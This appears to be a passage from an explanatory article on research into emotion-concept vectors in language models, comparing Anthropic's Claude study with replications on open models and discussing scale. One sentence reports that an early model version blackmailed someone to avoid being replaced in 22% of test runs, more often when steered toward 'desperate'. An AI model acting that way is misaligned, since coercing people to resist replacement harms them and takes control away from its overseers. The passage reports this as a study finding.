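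Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, gives evidence that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words, and that they affect behaviour. When the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking was increased and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, an early version did so 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

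The arrangement of the vectors resembles human judgements. The axis along which they differ most has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. A second axis has a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, or how intense the emotion is.

Other researchers have repeated the analysis on open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.76 for Apertus 8B and 0.83 for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model meant for phones and laptops. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found 0.72. The 95% confidence interval around Claude's 0.81 is about 0.75 to 0.86 if human ratings exist for all 171 emotions, and wider if they exist for fewer. Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B are both within that range, so these figures give no sign that the valence axis needs a large model.

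Arousal was less consistent. In the two small models, its correlation reached 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories but stayed below 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. A difference in this correlation between Claude and a small model could therefore come from the stories. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, about the same as Claude's, but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so he doesn't count the result as replicated.

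The models also differ in where valence appears. It is strong in the early layers of Gemma 4 E4B and fades later, while in Apertus it first appears around the middle layers. Hollowell found much of the arrangement, though not arousal, in his model's token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. A match in the overall arrangement may therefore partly reflect word meanings that almost any language model learns.

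### Why one large model gives no trend

The Claude study shows that emotion concepts are readable in a large commercial model and that changing them alters the model's behavior. This is evidence against the idea that linear directions disappear in capable models. But the study covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the effect grows, stays level or shrinks as models get larger. Comparing Claude with Apertus doesn't help much, because they come from different families and Anthropic hasn't published Claude's parameter count.

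The same applies to most of the 70B results described earlier, such as the first evaluation-awareness probe. The lie detectors for Llama 405B cover only one concept, but they are more informative about the effect of size because Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the same test on smaller Llama models.

For emotions, a comparison within one model family is feasible. *Gemotions*, an informal replication, extracted the same 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 4 31B, which belongs to the same family as Gemma 4 E4B. Running a single set of stories through both models, and through the sizes between them, would allow a proper comparison across scale.

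Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude. Its weights are closed, so outsiders also can't fit a map to it from an open model or test a transferred direction in it. Anthropic could run the stories through its smaller models. It could also publish the 14,535 similarities between pairs of its 171 vectors, which would let others compare how emotions are arranged in Claude and in open models of any size.
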